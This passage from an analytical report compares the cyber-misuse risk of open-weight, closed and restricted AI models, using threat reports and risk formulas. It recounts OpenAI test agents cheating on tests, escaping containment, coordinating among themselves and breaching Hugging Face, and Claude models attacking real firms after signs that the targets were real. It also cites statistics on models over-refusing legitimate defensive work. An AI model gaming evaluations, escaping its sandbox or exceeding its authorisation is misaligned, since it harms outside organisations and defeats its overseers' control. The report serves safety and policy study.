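GTG-50020 is better evidence that restriction can keep a determined attacker out. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach the pre-release model, and all of them failed. Restriction can also fail, as it did in April when people got into Mythos Preview through a supplier.

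#### Attacks on someone else's account

Several of these attackers also used stolen access to models. The activist ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the passwords that software uses to connect to a model. Affiliates of ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports Google's finding that criminals resell unauthorised access to high-performance models. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, a Spanish-language account of the same report from November 2026, says thieves sometimes ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and that the total reached $1 million in the worst case.

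Stolen keys weaken two of the reasons to expect attackers to prefer open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro was far cheaper than Opus in AISI's comparison, but an attacker with a stolen key pays nothing for Opus. Saxe thought logging discouraged attackers from using closed models. When the key is stolen, the provider's logs point first to its owner, although they still record the attacker's methods and targets.

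### Attacks with open-weight models

The clearest account of an attacker relying on open-weight models comes from Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek, but also deployed Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. He did little more than test Claude Code, and there were some traces of Codex.

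The attacker sent instructions through Telegram, and the DeepSeek agent then looked for exposed systems, chose among them and tried exploits published by others. In one session it identified 84 servers running a vulnerable product, judged that only one might be open to attack, and failed because that server lacked the settings the exploit required. None of the agent's autonomous attacks succeeded. The attacker also targeted more than 460 systems by hand and succeeded against three.

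Unit 42 nevertheless called the set-up "a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability". That fairly describes what the agent could attempt, but the confirmed harm came from the manual attacks. We also can't conclude that DeepSeek was worse than the Claude model used in the OALABS case, because the two attackers chose different targets.

NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, obtained scripts and logs showing hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek throughout their operations. A group called Grimfengxi used it to write exploits, and another, Teleboyi, used it to map a company's internet domains. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was "likely" DeepSeek.

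TeamT5 says state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. The timing suggests that AI helped, though the groups may also have received more staff or new orders. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said DeepSeek was relatively powerful and had few safeguards, while Western models took much more effort to misuse. The researchers had not yet recorded an attack with Kimi K3, which they believed was too expensive for hackers to run.

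Even these groups still use closed models. TeamT5 found that one of them, Slime22, used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's network. Another security firm, CyCraft, found that a company selling hacking software used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank.

Google's November report describes an attacker whose system, exploit_agent, connected to both restricted frontier models and open-weight models running locally. The system compared web software before and after a patch to identify the flaw the patch had fixed, then wrote and launched an exploit without human help. The connection to local models doesn't show how much they contributed.

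| Case | Open-weight model | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's attacker | DeepSeek and several others | Confirmed by session logs |
| Grimfengxi and Teleboyi | DeepSeek | Reported by TeamT5, which obtained scripts and logs |
| Huapi | Probably DeepSeek | Inferred by TeamT5 |
| exploit_agent | Unnamed local models | Connection confirmed, contribution unknown |
| A Spanish-speaking attacker in Talos' study | An "uncensored" model, probably an altered open-weight one | Inferred from the description |
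| The OALABS attacker | Qwen or Kimi | Hypothetical: he used closed models |

Not every attack with an open-source tool belongs on this list. On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that directs a language model through an attack. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), criminals had used it since at least August against targets in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other fields. Such a program is separate from the model it directs. GTG-50020 and GTG-50029, for example, used PentAGI, another free program of this kind, and both were misusing Claude.

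Sellers of criminal tools can also mislead researchers about which models the tools use. Google found that Xanthorox, a malicious service advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial models.

Some of these attackers may also have left records with DeepSeek or another company that hosts its models, although those records may be hard for investigators in Taiwan or the US to obtain.

Unit 42's case became public before Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. It therefore says nothing about how attackers use a stronger open-weight model.

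### Why the record favours closed models

Anthropic has published far more cases of misuse than most open-weight developers could, because it can monitor its own service. In one study, it analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, having found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Nobody can compile a similar list for a model that people have downloaded.

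Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on more varied sources: misuse of Google's Gemini model, other research, and cases in which Google's subsidiary Mandiant helped victims. The Mandiant cases can reveal the use of any model, but only if the attacker left enough evidence to identify it.

Cisco Talos studied logs from attackers' computers, so its evidence isn't limited to one provider's service. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these hackers used "mostly closed AI models". That result partly reflects which logs Talos collected, since they came from programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which people mostly use with closed models.

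Suppose investigators know of 20 attacks with public closed models and only 2 with downloaded models. If they detect half of the first kind, the estimated total is 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40. If they detect 5% of the second kind, the estimated total is also 40 (2 ÷ 0.05). The tenfold difference in known cases would then come entirely from the difference in detection rates.

These figures are invented, and the second estimate, for downloaded models, is much less reliable than the first. It would rise to 100 if 2% of attacks were detected instead of 5%, and fall to 10 if 20% were detected. Even if both detection rates were exactly right, chance would leave a 95% range of about 29 to 55 attacks for closed models and about 6 to 141 for downloaded ones.

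The small number of known cases doesn't show whether attackers use open-weight models rarely or often. Someone who assumes a low enough detection rate can get as large a total as they like from two known attacks, so a claim of widespread hidden use needs separate evidence for that rate.

Looking only at cases that came to light through the attacker's carelessness reduces the bias. The OALABS attacker ran his agents on a machine he didn't control. Unit 42 discovered its case because the attacker's agent had left a file server exposed, Google found exploit_agent on an exposed test server, and CyCraft's evidence came from thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive. Two of the attackers relied on closed models, one relied mainly on open-weight models, and one connected to both. Four cases are far too few to estimate shares, but they include both kinds of model.

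This sample is biased because it leaves out careful attackers. A skilled group that runs a model on its own hardware and deletes its files would probably not appear in any of these reports. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish. If so, the most capable users of open-weight models may be the least likely to appear in the record.

Counts of all attacks don't depend on providers, but they rarely show which model the attackers used. According to NTN24, Google counted an average of 8 zero-day exploits a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026 until August, when the count jumped to 22. GLM-5.3's weights came out on August 28, too late to explain much of that jump. Better closed models, earlier open-weight models or causes unrelated to AI could have contributed.

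### Public closed models as a third category

Comparing only open-weight and restricted models leaves out most of the attacks described here. The OALABS attacker, GTG-1002 and the groups in Anthropic's later report all used publicly available closed models. Restricting Mythos Preview did not stop these attacks, and the attackers would still have had access to Claude if open-weight models had been banned.

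Nearly anyone can use these models, so how dangerous they are depends largely on how well the developer's control works. That control helped end the espionage campaign after it was already under way, but it achieved very little in the OALABS case.

Stricter safeguards might prevent some of this harm, but the number of recorded attacks that used closed models overstates how much, because some attackers would switch to another model. The Spanish-speaking attacker in Talos' study did so when a model refused to help him find flaws in a Telegram app. The uncensored replacement worked quickly, and in at least one case his agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users. OALABS' researchers fear that broader refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, because attackers can turn to older or less restrictive models.

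As open-weight models improve and become easier to use, an attacker who loses access to Claude therefore loses less.

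## The Hugging Face breach: closed models attacked, an open-weight model helped the defence

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face when they were supposed to be taking a test. Nobody directed them, whereas people who wanted data, money or attention were behind the attacks in the threat reports.

### How a test became an attack

The test was ExploitGym, in which models try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran its models without the filters it uses on its public service so that it could measure everything they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Some of these were unintentionally impossible.

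METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three researchers to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the trouble usually began when agents stuck on impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 joined the attack.

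Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Greenblatt's (2026) summary attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available with safeguards.

OpenAI gives the sequence of events in its technical report of August 26.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices around this time |
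| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, but they advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI takes the affected service offline, repairs it and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed by accident, and shares them |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
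| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part |

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues had better evidence, the agents' recorded reasoning, and concluded that most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. It didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores. In some of the recorded reasoning, agents also noted that they were attacking an outside company, probably without authorisation, and then continued.

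In July, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's story as marketing until someone corroborated it. That was sensible at the time, but Hugging Face's logs and the METR investigation now support the main facts. However, the investigation was limited to six days on site, OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the researchers relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. METR took no payment for the investigation but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

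### The damage and the response

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also took credentials for many internal services and downloaded four private code repositories.

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's later summary, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related test. SANS, a security training institute, had earlier relayed the company's statement that no user data was taken. That statement now seems to understate the breach, because OpenAI reports that an agent downloaded a private file from a user's account.

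Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. But a criminal with the same access could have sold the credentials or tried to alter models that other companies download. The agents' narrow aim probably limited the harm more than any defence did.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. According to SANS, the company also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because its staff couldn't tell leftover test code from real malware.

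OpenAI stopped the test, shut down all work with that family of models by July 23 and locked away the weights. But it linked its agents to the breach only a week after the attack ended, and four days after Hugging Face published an account of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. A developer that can monitor a closed model may still not notice what the model is doing.

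### Anthropic's three incidents

The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations across six of those runs.

According to its prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access. It actually had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment.

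| Model | What it did | Result | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four runs | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data | Continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | 15 real systems ran it, and Claude used one security company's credentials to get further into its systems | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
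| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets | Broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Companies now run so many tests that even rare failures will happen, and these were hard to notice. The earliest dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 knew nothing about the attacks.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure. That is a fair description of the open internet connection, and Anthropic's models, unlike OpenAI's, didn't break out of anything. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the system was real but carried on. Anthropic also cautiously suggests that its newer models behave better, but three different scenarios can't establish that.

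### What restricting customers leaves out

Developers still run restricted models internally, often with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI's research model had no customers. Both companies had switched off their usual filters for the tests, and both say the protections on their public services would have detected or blocked this behaviour. If so, the public versions were safer in this respect than the internal ones.

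In its later report on misuse, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on any Mythos model. But Mythos 5 had already put malicious code on 15 strangers' systems by accident, with no malicious user involved. In the public record so far, the clearest harm from models closed to the public has come from their developers' own tests.

The incidents don't justify publishing the weights, because the developer would still have run its tests, and if the weights were public, everyone else could have run the same agents with weaker containment. The incidents support securing test environments as carefully as any other system, as Anthropic now recommends. They also mean that an estimate of a restricted model's risk should include the developer's own use.

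### Whether open-weight models have done the same

The reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR describe no comparable attack by an open-weight model. The closest behaviour described so far is much milder. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 copied code from memory after researchers had told it not to. DeepSeek did attack real servers in Unit 42's case, but on a person's instructions.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that open-weight models are safer. OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct their incidents because they kept records of the runs. A small company that accidentally lets an open-weight agent loose may not have such records or any reason to publish them. Its victim might also mistake the incident for an ordinary attack. When Hugging Face first disclosed its breach, it couldn't say whether the agents ran on a closed or an open-weight model.

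Capability probably explains part of the difference. A long intrusion requires the reliability that open-weight models have mostly lacked in tests. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Cheating on tests is an old problem in AI, so there is little reason to think only closed models will do it.

### Did closed models refuse to help the victim?

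Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the agents had done. It first sent the material to frontier models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It says that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and GLM-5.2 helped it decipher most of the agents' encrypted code.

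The account comes from Hugging Face, which has not named the blocked models or published the requests. The company also has a stake in the matter, since its business depends on open models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, notes that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed US restrictions on open models. The account is still credible, because OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the two companies made contact, and Anthropic tells its customers that filters may interrupt the analysis of malicious software.

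Some accounts of the breach claim too much. Forlini writes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the Chinese model, to detect the attack, but the company reported using it only for the analysis afterwards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle, but Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Cisco Talos says that the switch delayed the response, but not by how much.

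### Why filters confuse defenders with attackers

A defender who wants to understand an attack has to show the model the attacker's commands, but an attacker may send exactly the same text to improve those commands. A filter that checks only the text can't block the attacker without also blocking the defender.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3.

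| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Hugging Face was also analysing logs, but its logs were full of working attack code, which may explain why its experience seems to contradict the last row. In the study, models refused 30.5% of prompts with words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

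The models seem to refuse whatever resembles a harmful request, and good defensive questions do, so banning fewer words wouldn't stop them from refusing those questions. A method that predicted refusals from each prompt's overall meaning scored 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used attack-related words and claims of authorisation scored only 0.57.

Models refused more often when users said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of prompts containing such a statement, but only 13.7% of the same prompts with it removed. Attackers claim permission too, so there is good reason not to trust the claim, but treating it as a bad sign means more refusals for honest users. The study used models from 2024, so its percentages may not apply to current ones, but the text of a prompt still doesn't show who sent it.

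Developers address this by checking users' identities in advance. Anthropic's verification programme aims to decide on applications within seven business days, which is longer than the whole attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme only after the breach. A company can avoid the delay by applying before an attack, and much routine work needs no approval. Anthropic lists reviewing code, patching known issues and sorting security alerts among the tasks open to all its customers.

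### How much open weights help defenders

Privacy is the strongest advantage of using an open-weight model. The logs from Hugging Face's breach contained stolen credentials, and none of them left the company's systems during the analysis. Closed services can be hard to use with such material, even when the user is trustworthy. In April, the application form in Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* excluded organisations whose contracts stop Anthropic from retaining their data. Those organisations probably include some with the most sensitive data. Anthropic has since reorganised the programme, so the exclusion may no longer apply.

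DeGrazia notes in *When Frontier Models Say No* that investigators routinely process large volumes of data and that a local model has no rate limits. She teaches a course on local models, but says investigators shouldn't use only those. Cost also matters when there is so much data to process. At the prices AISI compared, GLM-5.2 cost a little over half as much as Opus 4.6 for the same amount of text.

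A small organisation can't easily have both advantages. If it can't run GLM-5.2 itself, it can rent the model cheaply, but then its data goes to an outside company, much as it would with Claude. Hugging Face had the hardware and staff because running AI models is its business. A hospital might have to hire a security firm that has them.

Being able to use a model without approval matters more to organisations that Project Glasswing and similar programmes left out. Delangue said that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". Attackers have the same freedom. GLM-5.2's weak safeguards worry evaluators, but they also made the model useful in the emergency. SANS advises security teams to choose and test an open-weight model before they need one.

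The open-weight model was four months behind the frontier, but that probably mattered little here, because Hugging Face used the model to read logs, which is easier than breaking into a network.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

An investigator can act on a model's answer immediately, for example by replacing a stolen password, but preventing the next break-in depends on repairs, which take longer.

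OpenAI's experience shows that a repair may not protect a system for long. The company finished closing one route to the internet on July 6, and by July 8 the agents had found another. On July 19, agents took control of an OpenAI machine through a recently published flaw that the company had not yet fixed on that machine. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its own software within five days of the agents first exploiting them, but most organisations have to wait for a supplier to fix the software they use.

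Installing a fix can take longer than writing it. Suppose a supplier publishes a flaw and its patch together, and attackers start exploiting the flaw 20 hours later, the average in the data that IAPS cites for April 2026. An organisation that patches every 30 days has about a 3% chance that its next update falls within those 20 hours. Patching weekly raises the chance to 12%, and patching daily raises it to 83%. Attackers never exploit most flaws, so a late patch does not always lead to a break-in, but using an open-weight model to find flaws does not get patches installed any sooner.

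For a flaw that nobody knows about yet, suppose both sides start looking at the same time with the same model. Let *F* be the time either side needs to find the flaw, *P* the time to write a patch, *I* the wait until installation and *E* the time to build an exploit. The defender is safe after *F* + *P* + *I*, and the attacker is ready after *F* + *E*. The system is therefore exposed for

(*F* + *P* + *I*) − (*F* + *E*) = *P* + *I* − *E*

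The time needed to find the flaw does not affect the length of exposure. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch the serious flaws Anthropic reported, and a monthly patch schedule adds an average wait of 15 days. GLM-5.3-Flash once built an exploit for known flaws in eight hours. Subtracting those eight hours from the two delays leaves an exposure of almost 29 days.

A defender who starts looking earlier does better than this, which is the argument for giving defenders a head start. A model can also help write and test the patch. Halving the time that takes would save a week, while moving from monthly to weekly updates would save an average of eleven and a half days.

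## How to estimate risk across all available models

Attackers choose among all the tools they can get, and if one disappears, they use another. A test score or a count of recorded attacks therefore can't show by itself how much harm a model adds. Estimating that harm requires working out what attackers would do with each set of available models.

### From attackers to harm

The estimate takes six steps.

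1. Divide attackers into groups with similar skills, money and aims. Tse and colleagues use four, ranging from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to actors with resources comparable to a developer's own team.
2. List the models that each group can obtain, including through stolen accounts.
3. Estimate how many attacks each member attempts in a year.
4. Estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds.
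5. Estimate the average loss from a success.
6. Subtract the harm that defenders prevent, including what they prevent with the same models.

For one group using one model, the expected harm in a year is

*H* = *A* × *n* × *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*)

where *A* is the number of attackers, *n* the attempts each one makes, *p* the chance of success, *L* the loss per success and *d* the share of the harm that defenders prevent. Suppose 200 attackers each try 50 targets a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause a loss of $20,000 per success. They would cause $4 million of harm, or $3 million if defenders prevented a quarter of it. Adding up the groups gives the total.

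It is easy to count defences twice. If *p* comes from a cyber range with no defenders, *d* has to cover everything defenders do. If *p* comes from real attacks, it already reflects the defences of the time, so *d* should cover only later improvements.

The groups also affect one another. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download. The skill needed to alter an open-weight model therefore doesn't limit how many people can use an altered copy.

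A model's contribution is the total harm with it minus the total harm without it, after attackers have switched to the next best tool. If *M* is the set of all available models, then

contribution of model *m* = *H*(*M*) − *H*(*M* without *m*)

The next best tool depends on the attacker's needs, and may be the cheapest or most private one rather than the one with the highest test score. A model's contribution to risk can also be negative if it helps defenders more than attackers.

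### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 attackers. Ten of them obtain a restricted model and each carry out five successful attacks a year. The other 990 use either of two equally good open-weight models and each succeed twice a year. Without AI, every attacker would succeed once a year. These numbers are invented, and for now every successful attack causes the same loss.

| Situation | Calculation | Successes a year | Change from today |
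|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 × 5 + 990 × 2 | 2,030 | – |
| Without the restricted model | 1,000 × 2 | 2,000 | −30 |
| Without one open-weight model | 10 × 5 + 990 × 2 | 2,030 | 0 |
| Without both open-weight models | 10 × 5 + 990 × 1 | 1,040 | −990 |
| Without any AI model | 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | −1,030 |
| With the restricted model published | 1,000 × 5 | 5,000 | +2,970 |

The open-weight models do far more harm today, since they add 990 successes and the restricted model adds 30. But the restriction prevents 2,970 successes, three times as many as the open-weight models add. These results are compatible, although someone could cite either one to argue that the other side has its priorities wrong.

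#### Why contributions don't add up

The two open-weight models together contribute 990, but each contributes nothing by itself, because its users would switch to the other one. A regulator who assessed them one at a time would conclude that both were harmless.

Comparing each model with a world without AI causes the opposite mistake. If all 1,000 attackers used either open-weight model, they would succeed 1,000 more times than without AI. Crediting each of the two with that increase gives a total of 2,000 additional successful attacks, though all three models together add only 1,030.

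The Shapley value, a method from game theory, is one way to divide the joint harm. It averages what each model adds to the total over every possible order in which the models could be introduced. In the example, it gives about 498 successes to each open-weight model and 33 to the restricted model, which add up to 1,030. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it doesn't predict the effect of withdrawing a model, since withdrawing one of the open-weight models would still prevent none of the successes.

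#### How many attackers have access

The ranking depends on the assumption that only ten attackers obtain the restricted model. If *x* attackers had it, the model would add 3*x* successes and the two open-weight models would add 1,000 − *x*. The restricted model would therefore add more than the open-weight models if more than 250 attackers, a quarter of the total, had access. A small leak wouldn't change the ranking, but large-scale theft of access could.

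#### How much each attack costs

A stronger model may also let attackers reach more valuable targets. Suppose each success with the restricted model causes *k* times as much harm as any other success. The ten attackers then cause 50*k* units of harm, compared with the 20 they would cause with an open-weight model, so the restricted model adds 50*k* − 20 units. The open-weight models still add 990. The restricted model adds more harm than they do when *k* is above 20.2.

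An average that high could come from very rare disasters. A report listed in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* considers a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid, which would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. If one in 500 successful attacks with the restricted model did 10,000 times as much damage as an ordinary one, and the rest did the usual amount, the average *k* would be about 21, enough to reverse the ranking. With 50 successful attacks a year, such a disaster would happen about once a decade, so a year without one is very weak evidence about which kind of model poses the greater risk.

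A high *k* is also a reason to keep the restriction. If all 1,000 attackers could use the restricted model for equally harmful attacks, publishing it would add 4,950*k* − 1,980 units of harm, or about 98,000 at *k* = 20.2.

#### How long the restriction lasts

The restriction prevents 2,970 successes only if it lasts the whole year. If a developer publishes an equally good open-weight model after five months, the restriction prevents 5/12 of that number, or about 1,238. GLM-5.3 came out 143 days, or slightly less than five months, after Mythos Preview.

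The benefit ends on the day the open-weight model arrives unless defenders use the five months to fix flaws, which can preserve some of it. If they fix enough that attackers with the strong model later succeed four times a year instead of five, they prevent another 583 successes over the remaining seven months (1,000 × 7/12), for a total of about 1,821.

#### Adding a public closed model

The example has so far left out public closed models, which attackers used in most of the well-documented cases. Suppose one is as useful to attackers as the open-weight models, but its safeguards keep out half of the 990. Today's total doesn't change, because anyone the safeguards stop can use an open-weight model. But withdrawing both open-weight models would now prevent only 495 successes, because the other half of the attackers would switch to the closed model.

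Perfect safeguards on the closed model would save nothing while the open-weight models remained available, but safeguards and the withdrawal of both open-weight models would together save 990. Assessing each measure alone can therefore make it look pointless or only half effective.

#### Counting the defenders

Withdrawing a model also takes it away from defenders. In the original example, removing both open-weight models cuts the total from 2,030 to 1,040. If successful attacks then rose by 95% because defenders had lost those models, the total would return to about 2,030. That increase seems large for the loss of two models that other tools could partly replace, but nobody has measured the effect.

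Treating the defenders' share, *d*, as a fixed percentage is also a simplification. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a flaw that attracts more attackers the longer it goes unpatched. In the main version of the model, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than defenders find and patch flaws.

A model that speeds up attackers a little can do a lot of harm when defenders are only just keeping up. Suppose one attacker starts exploiting a flaw once a week, the number of attackers grows at a rate *a* per week, and defenders repair the flaw at a rate *r* per week. The expected number of exploits is 1 ÷ (*r* − *a*), as long as *r* is larger than *a*. With a repair rate of 20%, that is 10 exploits if the growth rate is 10%, 20 if it is 15%, and 100 if it is 19%. In reality the supply of attackers is limited, and the paper also considers a version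 in which they eventually lose interest.

### Google DeepMind's method: which stages become cheaper

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used a four-stage method to study how AI changes the cost of an attack to the attacker.

They first drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malicious software and attacks through unknown flaws. This is much like choosing a basket of goods to measure inflation. They then used records of past attacks and experts' estimates to find the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise. Finally, they tested a model on tasks related to those bottlenecks and combined the results to estimate where AI might reduce the time, effort or expertise attackers need.

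Bottlenecks matter because saving time on an easy stage changes little. If an attack takes 100 hours and writing emails takes five of them, a model that halves the writing time cuts the total by 2.5%, while one that halves the time spent on a 60-hour exploit cuts it by 30%.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model tested, solved 11 of 50 challenges. It did best at tasks such as avoiding detection (40%) and worst at exploiting flaws (about 6%). These scores are out of date, but the gap between them shows why a test that covers only exploits can miss other ways a model helps attackers.

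Some developers have also defined dangerous capability in terms of cost or time. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework used a doubling of an operator's productivity, but OpenAI later dropped that threshold.

Lower costs don't necessarily lead to more attacks. If each attempt costs $50 less, a gang that already makes large profits may not attack more often, but a new group may start attacking. The framework produces a cost score, so an evaluator would still need to estimate how many attackers there are, how they respond to lower costs, and how much loss they cause.

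The method could cover several models if evaluators recorded the fastest available tool for each stage. Suppose that without either model, an attack takes 60 hours for the exploit and 40 hours for everything else. An open-weight model cuts these to 40 and 20 hours, for a total of 60, and a restricted model cuts them to 10 and 15, for a total of 25. An attacker who has access to the restricted model only while building the exploit, and uses the open-weight model for the rest, needs 30 hours. Brief access to a restricted model can therefore save almost as much time as permanent access.

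### SaferAI's method: from test scores to yearly losses

SaferAI, a French non-profit, tried to estimate the harm itself in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). For each of nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, it multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success.

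The risk estimate divided each attack into steps that all have to succeed. An attack's overall chance of success was the product of the chances of each step, given success in the step before it. The baseline used historical data and expert judgement to describe a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help.

The researchers then had to link a model's test scores to the numbers in the formula. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, they asked nine cybersecurity experts, for example, how many people would attempt the attack if a model could solve a certain benchmark task. The experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed them and revised them. A computer drew many random values from the revised ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

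Asking people about every scenario would have taken too long, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts for the other eight. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts expected a much larger increase in harm than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large. This gap is serious because most of the results depend on the simulated experts.

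The models of 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. No single factor explained the increases. The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, but Murray and colleagues think this was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline did. The drop is therefore weak evidence that AI hinders attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

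Multiplying uncertain numbers makes the result more uncertain. If each of the four factors could be too high or too low by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of four. If all four were off by a factor of two in the same direction, the product would be wrong by a factor of 16.

The method's biggest limitation for comparing open-weight and restricted models is that it assumes attackers have full access to a model's dangerous capabilities. A restricted model and an open-weight model with the same test scores would therefore get the same risk estimate. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. They also leave out how defenders would react, and warn that averages may miss rare catastrophes.

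Their method can represent a mix of models with different capabilities, although they ran it for only one capability level at a time. An evaluator could extend it by giving each group of attackers its own list of models, then recalculating the total risk after removing one model.

### A newer method that includes the type of release

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adjusts its estimate of a model's harm for how the developer releases the model. It estimates the added harm if the model were publicly available through the developer's service, then multiplies that by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for public access, less than 1 for restricted access, and can exceed 1 for open weights, because users can copy and alter the model.

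The researchers applied the method to a model at the level of Mythos Preview. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a restriction would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. This implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion in harm a year. They stress that they chose the inputs for illustration, and that the evidence is weakest on how well each type of release limits exposure. The 1.5% figure is a target, and auditors would still need to check whether any real restriction meets it.

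The method is a clear improvement for comparing ways to release the same model. But it measures harm against a world without AI, and its formula has no term for attackers who switch to another model. It would count much of the same harm twice if applied separately to two equally capable open-weight models. It would also give the same result for a new open-weight release whether attackers had nothing similar or could already download three comparable models.

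Evaluators could use the exposure factor to estimate which attackers can obtain each model, then use the switching calculation to find out how much those attackers gain over their next best option.

### How good the inputs are

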